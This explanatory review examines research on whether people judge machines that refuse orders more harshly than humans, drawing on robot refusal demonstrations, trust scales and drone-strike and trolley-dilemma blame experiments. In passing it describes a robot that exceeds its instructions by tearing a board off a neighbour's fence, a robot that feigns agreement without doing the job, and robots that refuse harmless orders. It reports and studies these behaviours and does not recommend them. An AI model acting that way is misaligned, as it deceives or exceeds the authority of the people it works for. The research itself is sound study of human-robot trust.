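# Do people expect more obedience from machines than from humans? Evidence on refusal, blame and trust

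## Obedience, refusal and trust: what is being compared

Artificial agents are robots, drones and software systems that act on instructions. Some can also refuse, which means openly declining an instruction and leaving the task undone. For example, a worker tells a warehouse robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit, and the robot refuses, saying that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations. A human employee might well give the same answer. Would people judge the two refusals alike, or do they expect more obedience from a machine and hold its refusal against it?

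Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, turned the warehouse case into a vignette experiment in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*. Participants read and judged a short story in which one robot blocks the exit as ordered and another refuses. The refusing robot earned more trust, as the researchers expected, but before testing this they had given reasons to doubt it. One was that people may expect more obedience from a machine than from another person. At the extreme, any disobedient machine might make people deeply uncomfortable, however good its reasons. The first suggestion is a plausible conjecture, but they cite no study for either, and their experiment could not test the comparison with humans because both agents in the story are robots.

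It also combines two conjectures that need different evidence. The first is that people expect more obedience from machines than from humans, which only a study that includes human agents can show. The second is that people are uncomfortable with any disobedient machine. A study of robots alone could detect this discomfort, but it may be limited to a minority, which an average can hide. If most readers trust the refusing robot somewhat more and a few want it switched off, mean trust may still go up.

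### Grounds for refusing

How people take a refusal presumably depends on the reason for it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the thing?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this?
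5. Normative permissibility: would the act violate any normative principle?

When one of the first three conditions fails, the robot cannot do what the person wants. When the fourth fails, the speaker has no authority over the robot, or the task is not its job. The fifth covers both breaking a rule and doing harm, which are worth keeping apart because either can happen without the other.

Briggs and Scheutz turned the last two conditions into a rule that a robot could apply. Write α for the robot and φ for the thing ordered:

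obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts an action as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation for ordinary tasks, but certain reserved tasks require an administrator's. In the demonstration, permission to decline comes from a single principle, that any agent may decline an act that could harm someone, the robot included.

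They tried this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a table. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, the movement routine failed, and the robot said there was no support. The person repeated the order. The robot had now recorded the missing support, so the safety principle blocked the order before any attempt to move, and the robot said that walking was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and it walked. The two refusals had different causes, first a failed attempt and then a safety principle, but someone watching would probably have seen only that the robot was reluctant to walk.

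In another demonstration, described in Armbrecht's *What if robots learn to say no?*, a person asks the robot to disable its obstacle detection and it replies, "You are not authorized to do that." The press found these demonstrations entertaining and slightly alarming. Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* quotes a British tabloid's "terrifying" and a Slate writer's "adorable." These reactions are anecdotal and don't show how the same papers would have covered a human worker who refused an instruction.

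Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that people's unease depends on the type of reason a robot gives, not on refusal as such. They say nobody should mind a robot that declines because it lacks the knowledge or ability, and that controversy begins when the reason concerns its role or whether the act is permissible. They did not measure this, but an experiment on broken trust, *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), offers some support. Explaining the violation as an error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only perceived ability and left perceived benevolence and integrity damaged. The results did not differ between human and robot partners. A violation of trust is a broader thing than a refused order, so this is at most a hint that "I can't" and "I won't" affect trust differently,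 whether a human or a robot says them.

The warehouse robot's refusal blurs this distinction. Its reply begins "Sorry, I can't do that", though it has just placed a similar pallet elsewhere without trouble. It cites a regulation, but there is also an obvious harm that the regulation is meant to prevent, which is people being unable to get out in a fire. A reader could approve of the refusal because the robot respects rules or because it shows concern for people, and the story gives no way to tell which.

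Briggs and Wasylyshyn call this sort of refusal constructive disobedience, in which the agent refuses an order so as to serve a higher rule, a norm or the order-giver's underlying intent. They contrast it with strict obedience, which means accepting and carrying out every order whatever the circumstances. They mostly have in mind cases where the order-giver lacks information. The worker in the story is giving commands from a distance and presumably would not have chosen the target spot if they had known it was in front of an exit.

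Disobedience can also include unauthorised action, meaning something the instructions did not permit. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot agrees, leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. It has refused nothing and has literally done as asked. People who say that disobedient machines worry them may be thinking of the fence rather than the emergency exit, and a survey question that mentions only "disobedience" will mix the two. Another form is sham acceptance, where a robot appears to agree but never does the job. Briggs and colleagues advise caution about it, partly because it may amount to deception. After an open refusal, the person who gave the order at least knows immediately that the robot won't do the job, and can argue, explain or find someone else.

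### Trust and how researchers measure it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine, so the definition can be used to compare the two. It also separates trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

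The definition does not specify which goals count. The refusing warehouse robot frustrates the worker's stated goal but serves another that the worker almost certainly has, so a refusal could raise or lower trust depending on which goal a reader has in mind.

More trust is not always better. Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in an agent matches its actual behavior. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Similarly, if a robot keeps refusing harmless orders, people who come to trust it less are judging it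 correctly.

A refusal may affect different kinds of trust differently. Performance trust is the belief that an agent is reliable and competent, and moral trust is the belief that it is ethical, transparent and benevolent. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) makes this distinction and reports a study in which 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into groups of their own choosing. The words fell into five clusters along a performance axis and a moral axis. But when people rate an actual agent, their scores for the five clusters tend to rise and fall together (correlations are often above 0.5), so people may distinguish these kinds of trust more sharply in their vocabulary than in their judgments.

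Briggs and Wasylyshyn used three established questionnaires:

- On the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), people rate how well each of 20 attributes, four for each of the five clusters, describes the agent.
- On the Reliance Intention Scale, people say how far they agree with ten statements about the system, for example that they could depend on it when the task is hard.
- On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI; the letters stand for human-robot interaction), people estimate what percentage of the time the robot will be, say, dependable or unresponsive, as the items in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) show.

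Some of these items are partly about obedience itself. The 14-item short form of the TPS-HRI includes "Follows directions" and "Perform exactly as instructed". A robot that refuses will lose points on these items, even from raters who admire the refusal. The HRI Scale Database's entry on the first version of the MDMT, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), lists "predictable" as one mark of reliability, and an agent that starts making exceptions may also become less predictable. Total scores can hide these effects, so it is useful to look at single items.

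Comparing ratings of robots and humans adds another difficulty, because people may not think a word like "sincere" applies to a warehouse robot. Chita-Tegmark et al. (2021) let people mark such items as not applicable, and the MDMT has a "Does Not Fit" option for the same purpose. Malle and Ullman report that people choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. The option prevents meaningless ratings, but if people skip the moral items for the robot and answer them for the human, averaging the remaining answers produces two scores based on different questions.

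Besides trust, studies of obedience ask what the agent should do, whether its act was wrong, and how much blame it deserves. Wrongness is a judgment about the act, blame is a judgment about the agent, and trust is an expectation about how the agent will handle the next order. Someone might say that the obedient robot should have refused and that blocking the exit was wrong, yet put nearly all the blame on the worker who gave the order. Someone else might think the refusing robot did the right thing but trust it less with tomorrow's job because they do not know what it will object to next. A third person might want robots never to overrule people and still find it absurd to blame one. Each of these positions is coherent, so a result about blame cannot be treated as a result about trust.

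### Testing for a double standard

An obedience double standard exists if disobedience, compared with obedience, costs a machine more approval or trust than it costs a human in the same case. To look for one, a researcher needs four versions of the story, in which a human obeys, a human refuses, a robot obeys and a robot refuses. The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences. For blame it is

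(robot refuses − robot obeys) − (human refuses − human obeys)

Suppose readers give blame on a scale from 0 to 100. All the numbers below are invented.

| Agent | Blame if it obeys | Blame if it refuses | Added blame for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Robot, pattern A | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Robot, pattern B | 20 | 60 | 40 |

In pattern A, the robot gets 15 points more blame than the human whether they obey or refuse. Refusing adds 20 points for both, so people are harsher on robots in general but not on their disobedience in particular. In pattern B, the robot and the human get equal blame when they obey, but refusing adds 40 points for the robot and 20 for the human. The double standard is the 20-point difference between those increases.

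A study that compared only the two refusals would find a gap of 15 points in pattern A and 20 in pattern B, but could not show that the gaps have different causes. A study of robots alone would show that people judge a robot less favorably when it refuses, but not whether their judgment of a human would drop by the same amount.

The test also works where refusing is plainly the better choice. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a human who blocks the emergency exit gets 60 points of blame and one who refuses gets 20, while a robot gets 60 for blocking it and 40 for refusing. Readers prefer the refusal in both cases. But refusing reduces the human's blame by 40 points and the robot's by only 20, a double standard of 20 points, as large as the one in pattern B. So people can approve of a robot's refusal and still hold robots to a stricter rule of obedience. The signs reverse when a study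 measures trust or approval instead of blame, because higher scores are then better.

Two problems can distort the calculation. First, rating scales have limits, so a robot that already gets 90 points of blame for obeying has little room to get more for refusing. Second, the cases are the same only if readers understand both agents to have the same order and the same ground for refusing. If readers take the human's refusal as a decision and the robot's as a malfunction, the study compares unwillingness with inability, and a difference between the two agents may really be a difference between the two grounds. Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse experiment avoids this second problem because it has no human agent, but it therefore fills only two of the four cells.

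## Reasons to expect people to be stricter with machines, or more lenient

Few theories about people and machines deal with refused orders directly, but several have implications for them. To predict an obedience double standard, a theory has to explain why refusing lowers people's opinion of an agent and why the size of that effect differs for a machine. A theory that explains only why people rate machines lower, whether the machines obey or refuse, predicts pattern A, with no double standard.

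"People expect machines to obey" can mean that people predict obedience or that they demand it. Someone might predict that a warehouse robot will block the emergency exit when told to, and also think that it shouldn't. Whether people's demands are justified is a separate question. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) model the demands that people make of one another in different relationships, and point out that the model doesn't settle whether those demands are good. Likewise, finding a double standard in people's judgments wouldn't show that it was justified.

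### Tools and servants

The most direct argument for a stricter standard starts from the idea that technology exists to serve people and should stay under their control. A human worker has some standing to refuse an order because she has a conscience, may be legally liable for what she does, and is under her employer's authority only in certain matters. None of this applies to a machine, so a robot's refusal is out of place even where a worker would be within her rights to refuse. This predicts a double standard like the one in pattern B, since the argument gives no reason to object to a machine that obeys.

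Earp and colleagues describe, but don't endorse, a common cultural view of technology as subservient. They use it to explain why people might hesitate to give an AI system the final say over an important decision, which may seem to them a kind of category error. Applying this view to a robot that takes orders is only a small extension of their argument, because a robot that refuses to move a pallet is also making the final decision, at least until someone overrides it. People may also dislike losing control, whatever they think about the machine's standing.

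Whether people see a machine as a tool or a servant may affect how they react when it refuses. If a drill won't start, its owner thinks less of the drill but doesn't blame it, whereas a servant who refuses is insubordinate. So people who see a robot as a tool should lose some performance trust in it after a refusal, and people who see it as a servant might blame it as well. People also accept tools that won't work when it's unsafe, such as a microwave oven that doesn't run with its door open. The tool view therefore seems to predict a double standard mainly for refusals that look like the machine's own judgment, and much less for those that look like a safety feature.

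Earp and colleagues suggest that the pattern of humans commanding and AI systems obeying may weaken as the systems become more capable. They imagine an AI teacher so good at the job that students come to feel obliged to hand in their homework when it tells them to. If respect for a machine's competence has this effect, the double standard should be smaller for machines whose judgment people trust. But experience with AI could also make people stricter. Earp and colleagues think that people who use endlessly patient and apparently loyal AI companions may come to expect such treatment as normal, and a refusal from a machine would then disappoint them more than one from a human.

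### A refusal as a fault

The perfect automation schema is the belief that automated systems work almost flawlessly. It combines high expectations of a system's performance with all-or-none thinking, in which a system either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Someone who holds the schema makes allowances for a person's mistake but takes a machine's mistake as a sign that the whole system is defective. The idea is part of research comparing trust in automation with trust in people, which includes Madhavan and Wiegmann's review *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007).

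The schema yields a prediction about refusals only if people see a refusal as a mistake. Some might, since the task remains undone and the warehouse robot even says that it "can't" do it. But blocking the exit is the more obvious mistake in that story. A person who expects near-perfection from a robot would expect it to notice the exit, and might judge the obedient robot more harshly than a distracted human worker who did the same. So the schema predicts that people will judge a machine more harshly than a human for refusing a harmless order, and it may predict the reverse for a dangerous one.

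The schema also covers errors in general, so a robot that drops a pallet should lose as much trust as one that refuses to move it. An experiment could test this by adding a condition in which each agent fails by accident. If the robot's extra loss of trust, compared with the human's, is as large for dropping the pallet as for refusing, then intolerance of machine errors is enough to explain the result, without supposing that people demand more obedience from machines.

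Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the schema but more recent research has contradicted it. Expectations may also depend on which human the machine is compared with. People could easily expect more of a robot than of a trainee, but less of it than of an experienced foreman, and if a story mentions only "a worker", readers have to decide which kind to imagine.

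### Predictability

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting an automated system into performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). They count predictability as part of performance. Refusing some orders makes an agent harder to predict, so refusal should lower the trust that rests on performance.

But this is equally true of humans. Lee and See draw much of their scheme from research on trust between people, including an account of close relationships in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. They also cite a field study of operators getting used to new technology, which found a similar progression from trial and error to understanding to a leap of faith. So predictability explains why an agent would lose some trust by refusing, but not why a machine would lose more than a human.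 It would explain that only if people relied more on predictability when dealing with machines. This is plausible when people first encounter a machine, because most people can guess roughly what a human colleague will object to but have much less idea what a robot will.

A refusal also gives people information about how a robot makes decisions and what its designers built it to protect, for example when it explains that it won't block an emergency exit. Lee and See hold that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone, so a refusal could make an agent less predictable and still increase overall trust in it. This happened in Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse experiment, where people rated the refusing robot as slightly less predictable but trusted it more. They might have rated a human who refused as less predictable too.

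### Leaders and followers

If people judge whoever fills a role by the norms of that role, they should treat a robot worker and a human worker the same way. This argument depends on people responding to machines socially, often much as they respond to other people, which researchers call the "computers are social actors" view. It also depends on people applying different norms in different relationships, which is the subject of Earp and colleagues' model.

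In the model, a relationship can serve four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each type of relationship combines them differently, and some functions are out of place in some relationships. In earlier work with an American sample, members of the group measured these norms for various human relationships. The norms predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did.

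Orders belong to hierarchy, which coordinates people with unequal authority to the benefit of both. The authority has limits. A commander can order a soldier around on the battlefield but can't tell her how to spend her time off duty. For the arrangement to work, Earp and colleagues say, several things ordinarily have to be in place:

- Leader and follower both have a stake in the outcome.
- Each is suited to their role.
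- The follower carries out reasonable and ethical instructions competently and with due deference.
- The leader earns trust through good judgment and by making use of what the follower can contribute.

A good follower can refuse some orders, because the duty to obey covers only reasonable and ethical instructions. If people apply the same norm to machines, they should approve of a robot that refuses to block an exit and disapprove of one that refuses a harmless order. They should judge a human the same way in both cases, so the double standard would be close to zero.

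An agent's role also affects whether its refusal looks like a fault. Earp and colleagues describe a chatbot that declines to talk with a lonely user about their personal life and suggests other sources of help. The reply would seem out of line, and perhaps the result of a programming error, if it came from a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it could seem a sensible limit if it came from a maths tutor. Researchers who compare humans with machines therefore have to give both the same role, or they may mistake an effect of the role for a difference between humans and machines.

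It is less clear whether AI systems can be good followers. Earp and colleagues think these systems finish tasks quickly, politely and without complaint. But a good follower must also judge whether an order is reasonable, ethical and legal, and Earp and colleagues doubt that present systems can do this or take moral responsibility for the result. If ordinary people share this doubt, they may give a robot's refusal less credit than a human's, even if they apply the same norm to both. People may also disagree about whether a machine belongs in a chain of command, which could affect how much they blame it.

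Despite these doubts, Earp and colleagues claim that AI subordinates morally ought to have ethical limits built in, so that they refuse certain commands. They see several difficulties with this:

- The limits typically bind the end user but not the designers, who can change them.
- Users can often get around them.
- People disagree about what the limits should be.
- A system may carry out an order that its rules permit but that is harmful in the circumstances.

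This is a claim about how people should design machines. It doesn't predict that the public will like the result, so a survey showing that most people wanted unconditional obedience wouldn't refute it.

Built-in limits also make it less clear whom the machine is disobeying. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI systems "layered" because a company shapes what the system does. A robot that refuses a worker may be doing what its owner or manufacturer intended. People who see it that way might be annoyed at the company and not judge the robot disobedient.

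### Selfish motives

When a human worker refuses to move a pallet, others may suspect that she is tired, lazy or annoyed with her boss. A robot doesn't get tired and gains nothing by refusing, so its stated reason should be easier to believe. Earp and colleagues mention that AI systems can make decisions without self-interest, but they count this among the qualities of a good follower and don't discuss what it means for refusals. Refusing should therefore lower people's opinion of a machine less than their opinion of a human. This prediction applies only to refusals, because a person who does a heavy job without complaint gives nobody reason to suspect laziness. The difference should be largest when a human would benefit from refusing, for instance near the end of a shift, and small when anyone can check the stated reason, as with the emergency exit.

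The argument assumes that people don't attribute motives to robots, but they may well do so. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 American adults a one-minute speech for or against legalizing medical marijuana. The speaker was either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and viewers learned whether the speaker had chosen the position or had to argue for it. They then guessed the speaker's true attitude on a scale from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it). The study excluded viewers who opposed legalization, so the speech against it was the unpopular one. When the speaker had to argue against legalization, viewers' average guess was 4.00 for the person, the midpoint of the scale, and 2.48 for the robot. Viewers took the robot to mean what it said even when they knew it hadn't chosen its position.

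If people treat refusals in the same way, they may see a refusing robot as stubborn. They may also see a robot that obeys an order to block an exit as indifferent to people's safety, while assuming that a human worker who did the same was just following orders. The bias would then lead people to judge the robot more harshly for an unpopular refusal and less harshly for a popular one. However, viewers formed a better general impression of the robot, but not of the human, when someone else had chosen the speaker's unpopular position. People might therefore excuse a robot for obeying a bad order. Both extrapolations are uncertain because giving a speech is rather different from refusing an order.

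Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, argue that people will judge a robot's responsibility partly by whether they see it as aware of the situation, acting intentionally and having free will. Someone who sees none of these in a robot has no reason to suspect it of selfishness, but presumably won't credit it with a conscience either. If the robot refuses to do something, that person might feel neither the suspicion nor the admiration they would feel towards a human who refused.

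### Moral decisions by machines

Many people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In one experiment in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants read that either a computer system or a colonel decided to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The missile either missed him and killed four children, or killed him and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Participants rated how acceptable it was for that agent to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The computer averaged 1.90 and the colonel 3.53, and the gap did not differ reliably between the two outcomes. In a medical story, where risky surgery on a child succeeded completely, the computer averaged 2.71 and the doctor 3.43. This seems to be partly because people think machines are less able to think and, especially, to feel.

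How this aversion affects judgments of refusal depends on what people count as making a decision. If they think the human made the decision by giving the order, then only a robot that refuses makes its own decision, and the aversion predicts a double standard. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* takes roughly this view and describes people as preferring machines to comply with human judges. But a robot that could have refused a harmful order and carried it out has arguably made a moral decision too. In that case the aversion lowers its ratings whether it obeys or refuses, which is pattern A. People may instead object mainly to a machine taking part in harm, in which case they would rate refusing above obeying by a larger margin for a machine than for a human.

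Bigman and Gray's experiments can't separate these possibilities, because in their stories the machine chooses to act and nobody gives it an order that it could refuse. Bigman and Gray also did not test whether the aversion is limited to moral decisions, so it could be part of a wider dislike of machines making decisions.

Still, two of their results are suggestive. When they asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer alone. By analogy, people might prefer a robot that points out the emergency exit and lets the worker decide over one that flatly refuses. When people chose between a doctor and a computer with equal success rates, 7% picked the computer, but 72% did when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. When separate groups each rated only one of the two,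 a higher success rate made no reliable difference. People may therefore show less aversion to a robot when an experiment presents it alongside a human than when each person sees only one of them, especially if the comparison highlights that the robot made the better choice.

### Predictions

| Argument | Cost of refusing for a machine, compared with a human | Lower ratings for a machine that obeys? |
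|---|---|---|
| Machines are tools or servants | Higher | No |
| Machines should be near-flawless | Higher if refusing looks like the mistake, lower if obeying does | Only if obeying looks like the mistake |
| Refusing makes an agent less predictable | The same, unless predictability matters more for machines | No |
| Norms belong to the role | The same | No |
| Machines have no selfish motive | Lower | No |
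| Machines should not make moral decisions | Higher if only refusing counts as deciding, the same if obeying does too, lower if people mainly mind the machine's part in harm | Yes, if obeying counts as deciding or involves harm |

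## Human and machine agents that cancel an approved military strike

Arguments about whether people are stricter with machines point both ways, so the answer has to come from experiments. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three that compare a human with machines. In their story, a human or a machine decides whether to launch or cancel a missile strike that commanders have approved. Cancelling goes against the commanders' approval, but it isn't quite an ordinary refusal, because nobody gives a direct order to fire. The experiments therefore fill all four cells of the two-by-two test, with "launch" in place of obeying and "cancel" in place of refusing.

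### The story

*Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, Malle's set of slides on this research, includes the text of the story. An Air Force pilot is flying a drone over a terrorist compound. Two suicide bombers are about to leave for a crowded area, where they would very likely kill dozens of civilians. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. Then the pilot notices a child playing just outside the compound. A computer simulation estimates an 80% risk that the strike would kill the child. The story ends with the pilot either launching the strike or cancelling it.

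Other participants read about either a fully autonomous drone with an AI decision system on board or an AI decision agent. The three agents and two decisions made six versions. Participants judged whether the decision was morally wrong, rated how much blame the agent deserved, and explained their rating in their own words.

The commanders approve the strike before the child appears, so they may not have known about the child, and an agent that cancels could be doing what they would have wanted. In that respect the case resembles the warehouse robot and the emergency exit. But cancelling leaves two bombers on their way to a crowd, whereas the warehouse robot's refusal has almost no downside.

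### Wrongness and blame

Malle and colleagues recruited 720 people for the first study. The table shows the share who called each decision morally wrong, with results for the drone and the AI combined.

| Agent | Launching is wrong | Cancelling is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 15% | 26% | +11 points |
| Machines | 28% | 20% | −8 points |

The share of people who objected was 11 percentage points higher when the pilot cancelled the strike than when the pilot launched it, but 8 points lower when the machines cancelled than when they launched. The obedience double standard for wrongness is the machine difference minus the human difference, or −8 − 11 = −19 percentage points. It is negative because going against the approved course raised objections to the human but reduced them for the machines.

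Blame showed the same pattern. Relative to the machines, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling and 7.2 points less for launching, which amounts to a double standard of about −14 points. Malle and colleagues put the size of this interaction at d = 0.22. (The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.)

This is evidence against the conjecture that people expect more obedience from machines than from humans. If they did, and if they saw launching as the obedient choice, both figures should have been positive.

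Most of the difference in wrongness judgments comes from the launches. People judged the agents fairly similarly when they cancelled (26% and 20%), but nearly twice as many objected to a launch when a machine was responsible. This suggests that going along with the commanders protected the pilot from criticism much more than it protected the machines. It doesn't show that people liked disobedient machines.

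### The chain of command

Participants blamed the pilot, the drone and the AI differently even though they thought all three ought to fire. In their later studies, Malle and colleagues asked what the agent should do, and between 80% and 83% said it should launch, with about the same figure for each agent.

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) point out that blame depends on the agent's reasons, and whether they justify the decision, as well as on the norm. If the norm and the outcome are the same for a human and a machine, and both acted intentionally, then any difference in blame presumably comes from the justifications people think each one had.

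Malle and colleagues think the relevant justification in the strike story is the support of one's superiors. People see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so the commanders' approval reduces blame for a pilot who launches and increases it for one who cancels. People less readily see a drone or an AI as part of that chain, so the approval doesn't excuse a machine that launches or count much against one that cancels.

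If this is right, people may have judged the machine that cancelled less harshly because they hardly thought of it as disobeying anyone, not because they thought it had a right to refuse.

Malle and colleagues have three kinds of evidence for their account. One is the reasons participants gave for their blame ratings. According to Malle's slides, references to the command structure were most common in explanations about the pilot, where they reached 37.5% in one condition of the first study and 35.6% in one condition of the second. No other combination of agent and decision exceeded 18.0% in the first study or 20.5% in the second. This fits the account, although people's explanations are not always a reliable guide to what caused their judgments. Someone who already thinks the pilot deserves little blame may mention the command structure only because it is the most acceptable excuse in the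 story.

The second study replicated the asymmetry when it compared the pilot with the AI. For the pilot alone, the difference between cancelling and launching was very stable across the two studies (Malle gives d = 0.55 and d = 0.58) and much larger than the interaction.

The most direct evidence for the account comes from a new version of the scenario, in which the pilot checks in again with the lawyers and commanders. They say that they could support either option and authorise the pilot to decide, so cancelling no longer goes against anybody. The account predicts that the extra blame for cancelling should shrink, and it did.

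The asymmetry also became smaller when the description made the drone sound less autonomous, which the account doesn't obviously predict. One guess is that readers who pictured an ordinary military drone thought of the people operating it, who do have commanders. If so, a machine's place in the hierarchy would depend on how much human involvement people imagine.

Some of these findings are tentative. One key test gave p = .07, which means that a result at least this strong would turn up about 7 times in 100 if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want fewer than 5. *AI in the Sky* (2019), a book chapter that presents the work more fully, reaches the same conclusions, but Malle still calls the role of justifications a "working hypothesis" in his slides.

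Giving the pilot more freedom tests only the claim about humans. The claim that people leave machines out of the chain of command still depends mostly on participants' written explanations. A better test would place a machine firmly under someone's authority and see whether people then blame it as they blame the pilot. The strike story mentions the commanders in one sentence and never has them speak to the drone, while in the nurse experiments a doctor gives the robot a direct order.

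### People who would not judge a machine

Many participants didn't think it made sense to blame a machine. They wrote that it has no moral compass or free will, that it is just a machine, or that its programmers are to blame. These participants made up 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, and Malle and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The rates in Malle's slides are similar, at 27.5% and 48.6%.

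There is a good reason to exclude people who think drones can't deserve blame. When they give a drone 0 points of blame, they don't mean that it chose well, so averaging their zeros with other people's ratings would mix two different opinions. But the exclusions cause two problems.

The exclusions make the groups less comparable. Participants were randomly assigned to read about the pilot or the drone, but after the exclusions the drone group consists only of people willing to treat a drone as a moral agent. The pilot group still includes people who would have been excluded had they read about the drone. The two groups may therefore differ in other ways that affect blame, such as their attitude to technology or to the military. This is more than a minor concern because the exclusions removed half of the drone group.

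The exclusions may also remove the people the conjecture is about. Someone who thinks of machines as tools, and so believes a drone should follow orders and not make moral decisions, could easily explain a blame rating by writing "it's a machine, it can't make moral choices" and be excluded. A study with this rule can measure how people judge a machine once they accept it as a moral agent, but it is much less able to identify people who would be uneasy about any disobedient machine.

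It's hard to say how the result would look if everyone were included. People who refuse to blame machines would probably give the drone low blame ratings whether it launched or cancelled the strike. That would shrink the difference between the machines' ratings for the two decisions but leave the pilot's ratings unchanged, so the pilot would still be the only one blamed much more for cancelling than for launching. The reversed double standard might then remain in the averages, but for the less interesting reason that some people don't blame machines for either decision.

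The share of participants excluded also varies between countries and kinds of machine. Komatsu and colleagues looked for the same kinds of remark in their experiments and found that 18.7% of Japanese and 25.1% of American participants ruled out a robot as a target of moral judgment, both well below the rate for the drone. People seem to find it easier to blame an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" or an AI than something they think of as an aircraft.

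### A popular strike

More than 80% of participants thought the agent should launch the strike. The study is therefore more informative about refusals that most people disagree with than about cases like the emergency exit, where most people presumably want the agent to refuse. When nearly everyone thinks an act is wrong, a commander's approval might do little to protect the reputation of a human who carries it out, so a machine would not be at a disadvantage for lacking that protection.

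Few people called cancelling wrong, which is a little surprising given how many thought the agent should launch. Most seem to have thought that the strike was the better option but that either choice was defensible. People might well judge a refusal more harshly if it looked plainly stupid, and the gap between their judgments of humans and machines might well be different too.

People may also have objected to the machines' launches because they dislike machines making life-and-death decisions. Bigman and Gray found this aversion in their own missile story, in which nobody gave the machine an order. If people felt the same aversion here, it would have raised the share who called the machines' launches wrong (28%), and the double standard would come out negative even if nobody cared about the chain of command. The equal support for launching is some evidence against this explanation, but it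 is not decisive, because someone can think the strike should go ahead and still be disturbed that a machine made the decision.

The version with the freer pilot is more informative because only the pilot's authority changed. The pilot's extra blame for cancelling went down, which a dislike of lethal machines can't explain. Both the chain of command and discomfort about machines that kill probably contribute, with the first mattering more for judgments of the pilot and the second more for judgments of the machines.

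### Sacrifice dilemmas without an order

The strike is a choice between killing someone to save a larger number of people and holding back. The same researchers have studied this choice many times in scenarios where nobody gives or approves an order, and found the opposite pattern.

In a coal mine, a repairman or an advanced repair robot sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Switching the train to a side rail would save the four but kill a single miner working there. The agent either switches the train or doesn't, and participants rate how much blame the agent deserves.

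Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give the figures from an American experiment that they and others reported in 2015. Komatsu and colleagues later repeated it in Japan with 503 participants, and also ran a variant in both countries at once. In the variant, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a load of coal and one worker onto the tracks. The last column in the table is the robot's change in blame for holding back minus the human's, as in the two-by-two test.

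| Experiment | Human intervenes | Human holds back | Robot intervenes | Robot holds back | Robot's change minus human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 | +37 |
| Japan, side rail | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | +10.4 |
| United States and Japan, chute | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 | +8.2 |

In experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the human and the robot almost equally for intervening. They blamed both less for holding back, but the reduction was larger for the human.

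These effects are small and not entirely reliable. The interaction was d = 0.18 (p = .06) in the Japanese experiment and d = 0.15 (p = .02) in the joint one. In the joint experiment, the gap between blame for the robot and blame for the human for holding back was d = 0.42 among Japanese participants and d = 0.24 among Americans, and the American result was not significant. The pattern is probably real, since Komatsu and colleagues cite an average interaction of d = 0.25 across American studies with more than 3,000 participants. It was also much stronger among people who had said it was permissible to intervene and then learned that the agent hadn't. They gave the robot nearly 17 points more blame than the human (d = 0.53).

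Small changes to the story can remove the difference in blame between humans and robots. Scheutz and Malle tested 199 people with a version which stressed that hitting the single miner would slow the train. Participants assigned 41.6 points of blame for intervening and 21.5 for holding back, with no difference between human and robot agents. Scheutz and Malle suspect that people treat the two alike when the killing is a means to an end, but they note that the new wording also put more emphasis on saving lives.

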